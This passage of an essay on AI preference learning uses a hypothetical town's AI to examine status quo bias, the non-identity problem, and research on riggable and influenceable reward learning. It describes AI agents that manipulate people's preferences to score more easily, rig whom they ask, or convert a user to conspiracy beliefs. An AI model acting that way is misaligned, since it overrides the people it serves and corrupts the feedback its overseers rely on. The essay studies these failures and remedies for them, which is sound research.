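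But it works only if attached people add a bonus to their own future's score, and they might instead lower their scores for other futures. If residents of idle took 0.7 off gather, and residents of gather took only 0.1 off idle, gather would score 0.1 and idle 0.2. Idle would win because its residents were more hostile to other ways of life, and the AI could easily encourage that hostility. With an even split of residents, averaging would still favour gather by 0.2.

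Christiano was therefore right that own-future preference can affect other decoupled schemes, but he gave little reason to think that it affects them more than his own. His proposal also relies on decoupling to prevent manipulation, so it has the same problem. It has an advantage when people say only what they want next, because someone who never compares futures can't favour her own. But the AI would then be scoring each future by its inhabitants' wishes, and "persuade" would score highest.

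He also thought that approaches without indirect normativity seem to avoid these problems only by being vague about what "values" means. This is often fair, because someone who tells an AI to do what people value hasn't said which people, or in which year. Once she does, those people become the evaluators, and they may favour their own future. But a written rule such as "keep ten years' water in reserve" is precise, and what it requires doesn't depend on how fond the residents of year ten are of their town.

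Such rules leave things out. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, forbidding the Pump to blow up the building leads to a future in which the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. An AI with the rule about water might fill its reservoir by draining the lake where the town's children swim.

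## Do people in fact favour the life they have, and are they right to?

The bonus b in those examples was an assumption. Christiano worried that people would prefer whichever future they live in, but he gave no evidence for this. Psychologists and philosophers studying other questions have collected evidence that partly supports him. It also suggests that much of the preference comes from love for particular people, which is hard to call a mistake.

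### Would you leave a simulated life?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers have taken this refusal as evidence that people want more than pleasant experiences. But everyone who considers Nozick's question already has a life outside the machine, and they might refuse only because they don't want to leave it.

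Felipe De Brigard tested whether people favour the life they have in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, apologises, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2018) describes how De Brigard varied the real life that students would have outside the machine, with 24 students for each version. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. When students knew only that real life was nothing like the life they had lived so far, 59% preferred to stay.

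Half the students turned down Monaco, which suggests that people are reluctant to give up a familiar life even for a real and very comfortable one. But with only 24 students in a group, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. De Brigard attributes such choices to *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same, but the students may also have had other motives, such as risk aversion, which *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also mentions.

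Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to write a version of Nozick's thought experiment in which neither life was the familiar one. He gave each student in first-year philosophy and marketing classes one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original scenario, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality. In the most neutral scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 45% of the 77 students given this scenario thought Boris should choose reality.

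Attachment to one's own life accounts for only part of that drop. In his 2018 slides, Weijers attributes 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making neither life the familiar one. The last 12 are the clearest measure of status quo bias. An earlier run in 2011 also found a 12-point gap, which fell just short of statistical significance.

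People do seem to value reality for its own sake. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone who valued reality could still recommend the machine, because Boris's life in it was much more enjoyable than his real one. He rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

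In De Brigard's story, a student who leaves the simulation also leaves everyone she knows. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people may choose the status quo to keep their relationships, and that this may be, in the words of the abstract of Weijers's 2018 talk, a prudentially rational decision.

Weijers's later surveys support Smith. Of 140 people offered a permanent place in an enjoyable machine, 42% thought they should accept. He then told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already moved into machines of their own, so there would be no contact with them either way, and 68% thought they should accept. Removing the chance to stay with loved ones therefore cut the share who would refuse by nearly half, from 58% to 32%.

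People still show status quo bias in choices that don't involve their families. In two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 participants, Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four classic scenarios. They found strong support for the bias in three of them, which involved dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing between college jobs. People don't usually love their investment portfolios, so "bias" seems a fair word for favouring the one they already have.

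### A photograph you can't exchange

Questions about imaginary machines can't show how people come to feel about something they really have. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied this in *Decisions and Revisions* by running a photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student photographed things that mattered to them at the university, printed two of the pictures, and gave one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while for the others the choice was final.

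Students whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could still swap did. Another group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Only one student asked to exchange a print, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis. By the last questionnaire, nobody could swap any more. The gap was still about the same, but it was no longer quite statistically significant among the 25 students who had lived with the choice.

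Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. So Gilbert and Ebert ran a second study, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. This time the students learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster. The chosen poster rose by about 0.7 of a place in the rankings of those who couldn't exchange it, and hardly moved for those who could. When Gilbert and Ebert described the study to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

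Later work broadly agrees, with exceptions. In *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked 130 students in Shanghai to pretend to hire one of three candidates. Those who could change their decision became less satisfied with it, although only three changed it. *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggests, based on three studies, that this is because people find it easier after a final choice to think of the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they rejected.

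But the effect may depend on the person and the kind of choice. *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a poster study in which people who settle for "good enough" were happier with final choices, while people who always look for the best were happier when they could still switch. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that being able to reverse a choice lowered satisfaction when people chose by quality, but questioned whether it does so for all decisions.

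A person in year ten of "idle" cannot exchange her last ten years for someone else's. If the effect holds for towns as well as posters, she will probably have come to like those years more than Ruth would expect at year zero. She might have come to like "gather" just as much, so the AI can learn little from her satisfaction about which plan was better.

This doesn't mean she is wrong to be satisfied. Her satisfaction is real, and Gilbert and Ebert think the mistake is in the prediction, because people forget how good they are at making the best of what they have. Their studies didn't test whether a student would give up her print to spare somebody else a loss, which is closer to what the AI needs to know about residents who live on evicted farmers' water.

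### A child born from an unwise decision

Philosophers have argued about a parent's attachment to a child, which is much stronger than anyone's attachment to a poster. Suppose Carol has a baby, Amy, at sixteen, against everyone's advice. Carol leaves school and has little money, which makes Amy's childhood harder. Amy's life is still well worth living. At forty, Carol adores Amy and is glad she had her. She also knows that if she had waited ten years, she could have given a child a much better start.

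A baby Carol conceived ten years later would have come from a different egg and sperm, so it would not have been Amy. Waiting couldn't have improved Amy's childhood, because she would never have existed. Carol's decision seems to have been a bad one, but it is hard to find anyone it made worse off. Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he discussed a similar case about a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child.

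The problem also affects public policy. If a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. Eventually, everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have existed under the other policy. They may have a lower quality of life, but if their lives are worth living, they can't say the policy made them worse off.

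Parfit partly answered this by comparing the outcomes instead of looking for a victim. He claimed that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the one where people have a lower quality of life is worse. Carol's decision was therefore worse, even though Amy has no reason to wish Carol had decided otherwise. On this view, a town could be worse than the one that would have existed in its place, even if none of its residents has anything to complain about.

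Parfit knew that the claim doesn't cover cases where the choice affects how many people will exist, and he never found a general theory that satisfied him. A more basic objection is that he ties harm too closely to making someone worse off. Elizabeth Harman, in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), argued that an action can harm a person by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or illness, even if they wouldn't otherwise have existed. Amy could then complain that Carol's decision caused her to go hungry as a child, and still be glad to be alive. But every life contains some pain, so anyone who takes this view has to explain why most parents do nothing wrong.

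### "I'll be glad I did it"

Suppose Carol is still sixteen and deciding whether to have a baby. She reasons that if she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she had it, so she should have it.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this kind of reasoning can fail even when the prediction is true and the later gladness is reasonable. She rejects the tempting principle that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge then than you are now, you should already have that preference. A similar principle does work for beliefs. If Carol knows that tomorrow she will have better evidence and will believe it is going to rain, she should take an umbrella.

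The same isn't true of preferences, because a preference can be reasonable even if it isn't for what is best. At forty, Carol reasonably prefers a world with Amy in it because she loves Amy. At sixteen there is no Amy to love, so Carol doesn't yet have the reason that will later justify the preference. She can predict that she will love Amy, but the prediction doesn't give her that reason now.

The same reasoning would also support waiting. If Carol waits ten years, she will love the child she has then and be glad she waited. Both predictions are true, but they can't both show what she should do.

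Harman can grant the obvious objection that later gladness often tells us something useful. People who dread the dentist are right to remind themselves that they will be glad they went, but they will be glad because their teeth are healthier, which is already a good reason to go. Carol can also learn something from her later attitudes if she compares them across all the futures open to her. If she would be equally glad of whichever child she had, her gladness gives her no reason to choose one over the other, and she can decide by the start she could give each of them.

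Some philosophers would give such predictions even less weight. White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, mentions Dan Moller's argument that anticipated emotions such as regret should count for little when people decide what to do. White thinks regret can teach people what they value, which they don't always know beforehand. For example, a woman who is unexpectedly distraught when a relationship ends may discover that it mattered more to her than she had thought.

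### What Carol can't regret

Harman's Carol shouldn't use her later gladness to justify the decision. R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), asks what she can honestly feel about it afterwards. His answer relies on what he calls the affirmation dynamic, which goes roughly like this:

1. Carol loves Amy, so she is glad without any conditions that Amy exists.
2. Amy wouldn't exist if Carol had waited.
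3. To be glad of something without conditions, Carol must also accept what it took to bring it about.
4. So, all things considered, Carol can't wish that she had waited.

Wallace doesn't think this makes the decision right. It was unwise when Carol made it, and loving Amy gives her no new argument for it. Carol can regret parts of what happened, such as leaving school, but she can't feel what Wallace calls *all-in regret*, a settled sorrow about the decision as a whole, with no conflicting feelings.

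He argues that many comfortable lives depend on past and present injustice, so people who are unconditionally attached to such lives seem committed to affirming the injustice too.

This makes Omar's case harder. If Wallace is right, Omar might find on reflection that he can't wish, all things considered, that the AI had left the farmers alone, because his marriage and children depend on what happened. He could then truthfully tell the AI that he doesn't wish it had acted differently, though he would also say, if asked, that the evictions were wrong.

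Critics can attack Wallace's third step. Someone whose grandparents met as refugees owes her existence to a war. She can be glad to be alive and still wish, for the sake of the millions who died, that the war had never happened. Wallace can reply that she hasn't faced what she is wishing for. But it isn't obvious that love for one's own life has to outweigh everything, and some people, perhaps including Omar, seem able to want the better history even though it wouldn't include them.

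Regret is an awkward guide even for people who can feel it. White describes how it can shift with circumstances. Someone who worked late to finish an article may be glad she did when the article wins her a fellowship, and regret it when she notices she has lost touch with her friends. The AI's record of residents' regrets might depend on which week of year ten it examined.

People can also regret a good decision. In an example that White takes from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli, Jackie is equally drawn to modern dance and architecture, and equally talented at both. Whichever she chooses, she will miss the other. A town that kept its river might also miss the schools it could have had, but this regret would be no reason for the AI to drop the future with the river.

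### Choosing without knowing what you will value

We have assumed so far that Carol at sixteen could predict fairly well how she would feel, but L. A. Paul doubts this. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child.

Such experiences make it hard to work out an expected utility. If Carol can't know what it is like to be Amy's mother, she can't use that to value the outcome. And if motherhood will change her values, it isn't clear whether she should use her present values or her later ones. Paul suggests that Carol could instead choose according to whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

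Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are unimaginable in this way. Even if they were, she argues, a woman like Carol could still decide rationally, without knowing what motherhood is like from the inside, by relying on what other people, including many mothers, tell her about its value.

Harman then considers a problem with these witnesses. Parents are reasonably glad that their children exist, and they may take that gladness as evidence about the value of becoming a parent. The people who know most about being Amy's mother or Omar's neighbour are also the people most attached to that life. The AI has the same problem with its witnesses from year ten.

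Richard Pettigrew offers a method for the second half of Paul's problem, where a choice changes the chooser's values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person at different times a little like a group of people, and combines their judgements in a weighted sum:

value of future f = sum over times t of w(t) × u(t, f)

Here u(t, f) is how highly the person at time t in future f would rate that future, and w(t) is the weight the person deciding gives to that time. If the future is uncertain, she averages over the possibilities. Past selves can count too. Carol at ten may have worked hard because she wanted to be a doctor, and Pettigrew thinks such earlier wishes can still deserve some weight in her decision.

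With invented ratings out of ten, Carol's choice might look like this:

| Choice at sixteen | Carol at ten | Carol at sixteen | Carol at forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a baby now | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Wait ten years | 8 | 7 | 7 |

If Carol's views at all three ages count equally, waiting scores 7.3 and having the baby scores 5.3. If Carol at forty gets a weight of 0.6, Carol at sixteen 0.3 and Carol at ten 0.1, having the baby scores 7.4 and waiting 7.1. So the choice of weights can decide the answer, and Carol has to make it at sixteen, before she has lived most of the life in question. Her ratings at different ages also need a common scale, as the possible Ruths' ratings did.

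The most serious objection concerns the last column, where each older Carol rates only the life she has had. Perhaps the Carol who waits gives hers a 7 because she has become ambitious and hard to please, while the other gives hers a 10 because she has stopped wanting much. The sum therefore favours whichever choice makes her easier to satisfy. An AI that let the inhabitants of each future rate that future would likewise have an incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

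Pettigrew could give less weight to a later self whose values have changed in a way that Carol rejects now. That would guard against a drug that made her delighted with anything. But it would also count against an older Carol who had learned something worthwhile, and at sixteen she may not be able to tell that kind of change from the drug's effect.

### Telling bias from attachment

Omar's frightened claim to be content is a biased report, which an AI could correct if it found out what he really thinks.

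A report can also be sincere but wrong. Suppose a resident of "idle" says that the empty reservoir has served the town as well as a full one would have. She believes it, perhaps because people more easily notice the good points of what they are stuck with. But her claim is about the town, and records of the drought could show it is false. Similarly, a student who insists that the poster she took home shows the better painting, but would have said the same of the other poster if she had taken that one, probably hasn't learned much about painting.

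Carol would also have loved a different child if she had waited. That makes her look rather like the student with the poster, but her love for Amy isn't a mistake. She doesn't claim that Amy is better than the child she might have had, so nobody can refute her by showing that the other child would have been healthier or cleverer. She may even agree that it would have been better to wait and still be glad that she didn't wait.

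It helps to ask separately which future was better and which one the person wants to have happened. A resident who gets the first question wrong because she is used to her own town may change her mind when she sees the evidence. But if she says that "gather" would have been better, and that she is still glad of "idle" because her daughter was born there, more evidence won't help, because she already has the facts and a good reason for her preference.

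Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). People who think it would be bad to change something in either direction should explain why it happens to be best exactly as it is. Somebody who rejects both a larger and a smaller reservoir may have no explanation except habit. Omar would have another explanation, because either reservoir would have led to a slightly different decade, in which his children would probably not have been born.

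Real answers will usually mix the two. Weijers's surveys found that relationships account for a good part of the reluctance to leave a familiar life, but the surveys can't separate the two in any one person, and Omar may not be able to either. Subtracting the whole bonus from his rating would remove the effect of his love for his family along with some errors.

The AI may still have good grounds to leave that love out when it compares futures in year zero. Harman's argument suggests one, which is that the attachment doesn't exist yet and so gives nobody a reason to bring about the life that would create it. But leaving the love out is a decision about whose point of view should count before the AI acts. The AI would be overruling the Omar it predicts, and it couldn't justify this by claiming he had made a mistake.

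## Can people's preferences be made safe from the AI's influence?

Whichever point of view the designers choose, the AI still has to find out what people want from that point of view, and it may be able to change the answer in the process. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent has a reason to change the answer. They studied agents that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it, as the town's AI would.

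In the main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. She asks one of her parents and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so she scores 10 if she ends up aiming to be a banker and 1 if she ends up aiming to be a doctor.

If her parents agree, asking either one tells her something that was already true. But if she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she learns nothing by asking, and she chooses her goal by choosing whom to ask. If she only cares about a high score, she will ask her mother.

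### Learning that an agent can't steer

A history h is the full record of what an agent did and observed, and a reward function R gives every complete history a number. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the possible reward functions:

P(R | h, ρ) = the probability of reward function R after history h

The child's rule gives banking a probability of 1 after any history in which a parent said "banker".

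Let μ stand for an *environment*, which includes how the world and the people in it would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so let ξ stand for its initial beliefs about that. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h, ρ) = sum over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

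Here η is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each R in each environment. The agent's actions affect only the last factor, so they can change what the agent learns but not the facts it is learning about.

*Unriggable* is a weaker property. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that are possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the average it expects to end up with:

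sum over h of P(h | π, ξ) × e(h) = the same for every policy π

The same has to be true from every later point in the history, as well as from the start.

To see the difference, suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. The child then has an even chance of either goal whichever parent she asks, so her process is unriggable. But in one of the four possible environments, her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", so her choice of whom to ask determines which goal she becomes certain of. No fact about that environment could justify both conclusions, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

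Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments, in which every response is settled in advance, is always large enough. An agent would behave the same way under either process.

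The counterpart may have odd goals, though. If both parents would say "banker", the child's new goal is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward, which nobody in her family suggested. So the converse is about averages, and it doesn't show that an unriggable process is learning what anyone wants.

### Worse by every standard

Riggable learning can lead an agent to do something that is worse for it whichever goal is right. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward function:

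| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal | Goal she adopts | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking her father is better by 1 point in both score columns. She still asks her mother, because that gives her the easier goal and a final score of 9.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this one, where the loss is certain under every reward function it might adopt. They also prove that if a process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice.

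The persuade plan is nearly such a sacrifice. Gather satisfies the residents' original wishes much better, and could satisfy the few they have left after the campaign just as well.

A riggable agent may also avoid asking people what they want. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could walk to the mother, the father, some money or a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the agent treated the two goals as equally likely, so it went straight to the money and expected 4.9 points. Scored by the answer the parents would have given, it got −0.1. An agent that took that answer into account without having to ask went to the stethoscope and got 0.9. A town's AI with the first agent's fault might never hold the public meeting where somebody would ask for a flood wall.

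### Changing wishes without changing the odds

Making the process unriggable would prevent these problems, but it wouldn't prevent manipulation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

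The town's AI could do something similar. Suppose year ten is equally likely to be dry or wet, and residents would want water in a dry year and a flood wall in a wet one. The AI could run a campaign that makes them want a flood wall in a dry year and water in a wet one. Each wish is still as likely as before, but now the AI can satisfy people with almost no effort. To rule this out, the process has to be uninfluenceable.

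### What people would have said without the AI

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any reward-learning process into one that the agent can't influence. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that reward. If they tell it to maximise whatever is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own instructions. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this doesn't change what that person would have written without it.

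This is *counterfactual preference learning*. The AI learns what people would have wanted under a default policy, π₀, such as doing nothing:

P(R | η₀, μ) = sum over h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side contains the default policy but not the policy the AI actually follows. In the town, the AI would try to meet the wishes residents would have had in year ten if it had never bought land, advertised or advised anyone.

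Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the grid as well. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent went to the father, who was nearer, for an expected average of 5.2 points. The counterfactual agent's default was to walk to the mother, so it went to her and got 5.0. Scored by what the mother would have said, the ordinary agent got only 2.45. This comparison is a little unfair, since Armstrong and colleagues counted the mother's answer as correct only because she was the default. Someone has to choose the default, and if they choose a bad one, an AI can still follow it perfectly.

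### Following the arrows

A *causal influence diagram* makes it easier to see what the counterfactual does and doesn't remove. It has squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for whatever the agent is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to find what an agent might want to influence as a means to a higher reward. An agent can have this reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward.

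If the AI scores a future by what residents actually say, the relevant paths are:

AI's actions → residents' opinions → score

AI's actions → condition of the town → score

With the counterfactual, they become:

AI's actions → residents' opinions

AI's actions → condition of the town → score

opinions people would have had without the AI → score

Residents' real opinions no longer affect the score, and the AI's actions don't affect the counterfactual opinions, so the AI can't raise its score by talking people out of their wishes.

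This conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. A missing path proves that the agent has no reason to control something, but a path shows only that it might have one. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds that the diagram has to show the full causal structure. Two diagrams can fit the same probabilities and still lead to different conclusions about what the agent has a reason to control.

The second diagram above leaves out the arrow from residents' opinions to the condition of the town, which they affect by voting, selling land and watering their lawns. Adding it restores a path from the AI's actions through people's opinions to the score. Although the AI no longer has a reason to make people easier to please, it may still have one to change their opinions so that they act in ways that raise the score. For example, if the residents of the untouched town would have wanted to keep the river,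 the AI has a reason to persuade the real residents to vote for keeping it.

The AI can also change opinions without having any reason to. Suppose it keeps the river and builds a reservoir, people start sailing there, and by year ten half the town cares more about sailing than farming. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same test on the diagram to decide whether an agent could intend an outcome and whether it could have an incentive to control it. If the diagram has no path from opinions to the score, the AI didn't intend to change what the town cares about, but it still did. The score doesn't count people's real opinions, so the AI also has no reason to avoid changing them.

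*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) distinguishes manipulable states, where deliberate actions can easily cause harm, from unstable states, where actions can easily cause harm unintentionally. Removing the path protects people's opinions if they are manipulable but stable. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that many real settings are stable, and cite the 2022 paper's simulated recommender system as an unstable example. They therefore count any systematic change as influence, intended or not, if people's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the AI done nothing.

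### Questions the untouched town never faces

Now suppose that by year ten the AI has saved enough water to supply the next valley as well, and the town has to decide whether to share it. The AI is supposed to do what people in the counterfactual town want, but that town has no reserve, so nobody there has formed a view on sharing one.

The AI could predict what people would say if somebody described the choice to them. They would then be judging a situation they had never lived in, as Ruth was at year zero. Their answer would also depend on the wording. If the AI could choose the wording, it could steer the answer, and the process would be influenceable again. Designers could fix the wording in advance, but then they would need to foresee the choice.

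The AI could instead predict what people would want after living with a reserve for a few years. But someone has to build the reserve, and if the AI builds it, the AI has not left those people alone.

The untouched town isn't neutral either, because the mining firm could still advertise there, just as the marketer would still reach Ruth if the AI did nothing. A default under which the AI only keeps outsiders from manipulating people seems better, but the designers would then have to define manipulation, which the counterfactual was supposed to make unnecessary.

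For choices that people already understand, such as whether to keep the river, I would expect the remedy to work much better.

 

### A model in which people change

Real people change whatever the AI does, so Carroll and colleagues put the changes into the model. They extend the Markov decision process, the simplified world that Turner and colleagues used to study power. Besides the state of the world, s, their version has a state of the person, θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and moods:

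T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a leads to world s′ and person θ′

R_θ(s, a, s′) = how a person in state θ would rate that step

A person in one state can rate a step that happens while they are in another. For example, they can disapprove today of a trick they would enjoy while it was working on them.

In one example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates a step without them 10 and a step with them −100. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then rates each further step with them 100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, leaving him alone for two steps scores 20 and converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him.

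Making the AI less far-sighted would save Bob, but it doesn't work in general. A recommender system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if users later lose trust in it. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence scores −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while leaving people alone scores 1 per step. Influence has the higher total for an AI that looks between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not for one that looks less far or farther. If each step were a year, the town's ten-year planner would choose influence.

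### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise. Most of them differ in which version of the person gives the ratings:

| Definition | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment rates that moment | The AI converts Bob because he will enjoy it later |
| Final reward | The person at the end rates everything | The AI can do anything that people end up approving of |
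| Initial reward | The person at the start rates everything | People can't change their minds, and an old ambition can make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time, but preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | The AI can often do nothing useful |
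| Myopic reward | The person now rates only the next step | The AI plans badly and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person rates everything | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the real person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must rate the plan at least as high as inaction | One objection can rule out everything except inaction |

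Real-time and final reward would both favour persuasion if the residents' contentment lasted long enough. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after it has had a chance to influence them.

Under initial reward, the AI can't change the ratings people have already given, but it can still change what they want and then act against their new wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet. He becomes one with the AI's encouragement, but he hates it and loses the desire. The AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to, even though he now rates every step −10.

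The natural shifts definition is close to the counterfactual remedy and gives the same result. Without the AI, Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so the AI makes him a poet.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a plan to be at least as good as inaction according to every version of the person that could come about. Among the plans that qualify, the AI picks one that it can't improve on for one version without doing worse for another.

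In the town, idle counts as inaction. If the AI could provide the persuaded residents' three small wishes under any plan, gather, idle and persuade would all score 1.0 by those wishes. By the original ten wishes, gather scores higher than idle, and idle scores higher than persuade. So gather passes and persuade fails. This is the right answer, and reaching it doesn't require deciding which residents to believe.

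However, this approach does not work if residents prefer their own future. If even one possible resident of idle is attached enough to her future to rate it above gather, gather fails too and the AI leaves the reservoir empty. One such resident made little difference when designers averaged over residents, but here she can rule out gather by herself.

Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In their example, Diana is slumped on her sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would say the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. A designer could add more detail to the model to tell the cases apart, but she would have to know which details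 matter morally.

They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Limiting how far people move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that AI systems will change people's preferences anyway, so designers should set limits on the change. The AI would aim for people's wellbeing, as best it could estimate it, using only plans that stay within those limits. One of them caps influence:

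shift(t) = distance between people's average preferences at time t under the AI's plan and under a baseline plan

shift(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and the sum of all the shifts ≤ B

The baseline might be the AI doing very little or, for an AI tutor, what a human tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the total distance from the baseline at any time, which is more useful against slow persuasion. If distance is the number of missing wishes, and a campaign removes one of the residents' ten wishes each year, a δ of 3 would stop the campaign after the third year.

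The sum works less well. One wish that changes in year one and stays changed adds 1 every year, so it uses up a B of 10 by year ten. A good course on flood risk would add as much to the sum as a misleading advertisement if each permanently changed one wish. The cap also compares averages, so it has the same weakness as unriggability. If an AI would make a resident a fanatical farmer in half of its predicted futures and a fanatical industrialist in the other half, the average might not shift.

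Another limit requires that people at the end don't regret how they got there. Persuade would pass because its residents are content, and plan C might pass because Omar loves his family. Kanwal and Tran also want the AI not to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. That would rule out advertisements that lie about the drought, but not ones that just make brown lawns look attractive.

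Under their remaining limits, the AI shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and when it is unsure what people want, it should protect their ability to shape their own future. This is similar to gathering flexible influence, except that the people have to hold the influence themselves, so influence that the AI held in reserve and refused to hand over wouldn't count.

Kanwal and Tran offer a framework but report no experiments. They leave others to choose the baseline, the limits and the way of measuring distance, and acknowledge that these choices involve moral judgements.

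### Does the delegation chain pass?

These results suggest that, to keep preferences stable while an AI learns them, the AI's target should depend on facts that its own conduct can't change, and the people who set the target should understand the choices the AI will face. Side effects need a separate limit. Someone also has to decide which changes in people are welcome, because the ratings alone don't determine that.

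The delegation chain does well on the last of these. Carroll and colleagues regret that people in their model can't directly rate a change from one version of themselves to another. In the chain, each person rates such a change when she decides how far to trust a possible successor.

The people in the chain can also live with new choices before judging them, unlike the residents of the untouched town. But the AI has shaped the futures they live in. The only limit on side effects is each person's judgement of the next, and a change of one wish a year can get past that.

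Whether the AI can change its target depends on when it works out the chain. Suppose it does so once, in year zero, from a fixed set of possible futures. Who trusts whom is then a fact about how people would respond to various actions, and the definition of an environment includes such facts. The AI uses the same final judge whichever action it takes, so the process is uninfluenceable. The judge could still be a bad one, since the chain could have led to someone a campaign had persuaded. But the AI would have no reason to run that campaign just to change its target.

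However, Christiano and colleagues' definition uses whatever set of futures the AI is considering. If the AI can choose where to search, it can choose which people are available to be trusted. In the versions where people also judge their own surroundings, or say what they want for their own future, the AI's actions affect the score again.

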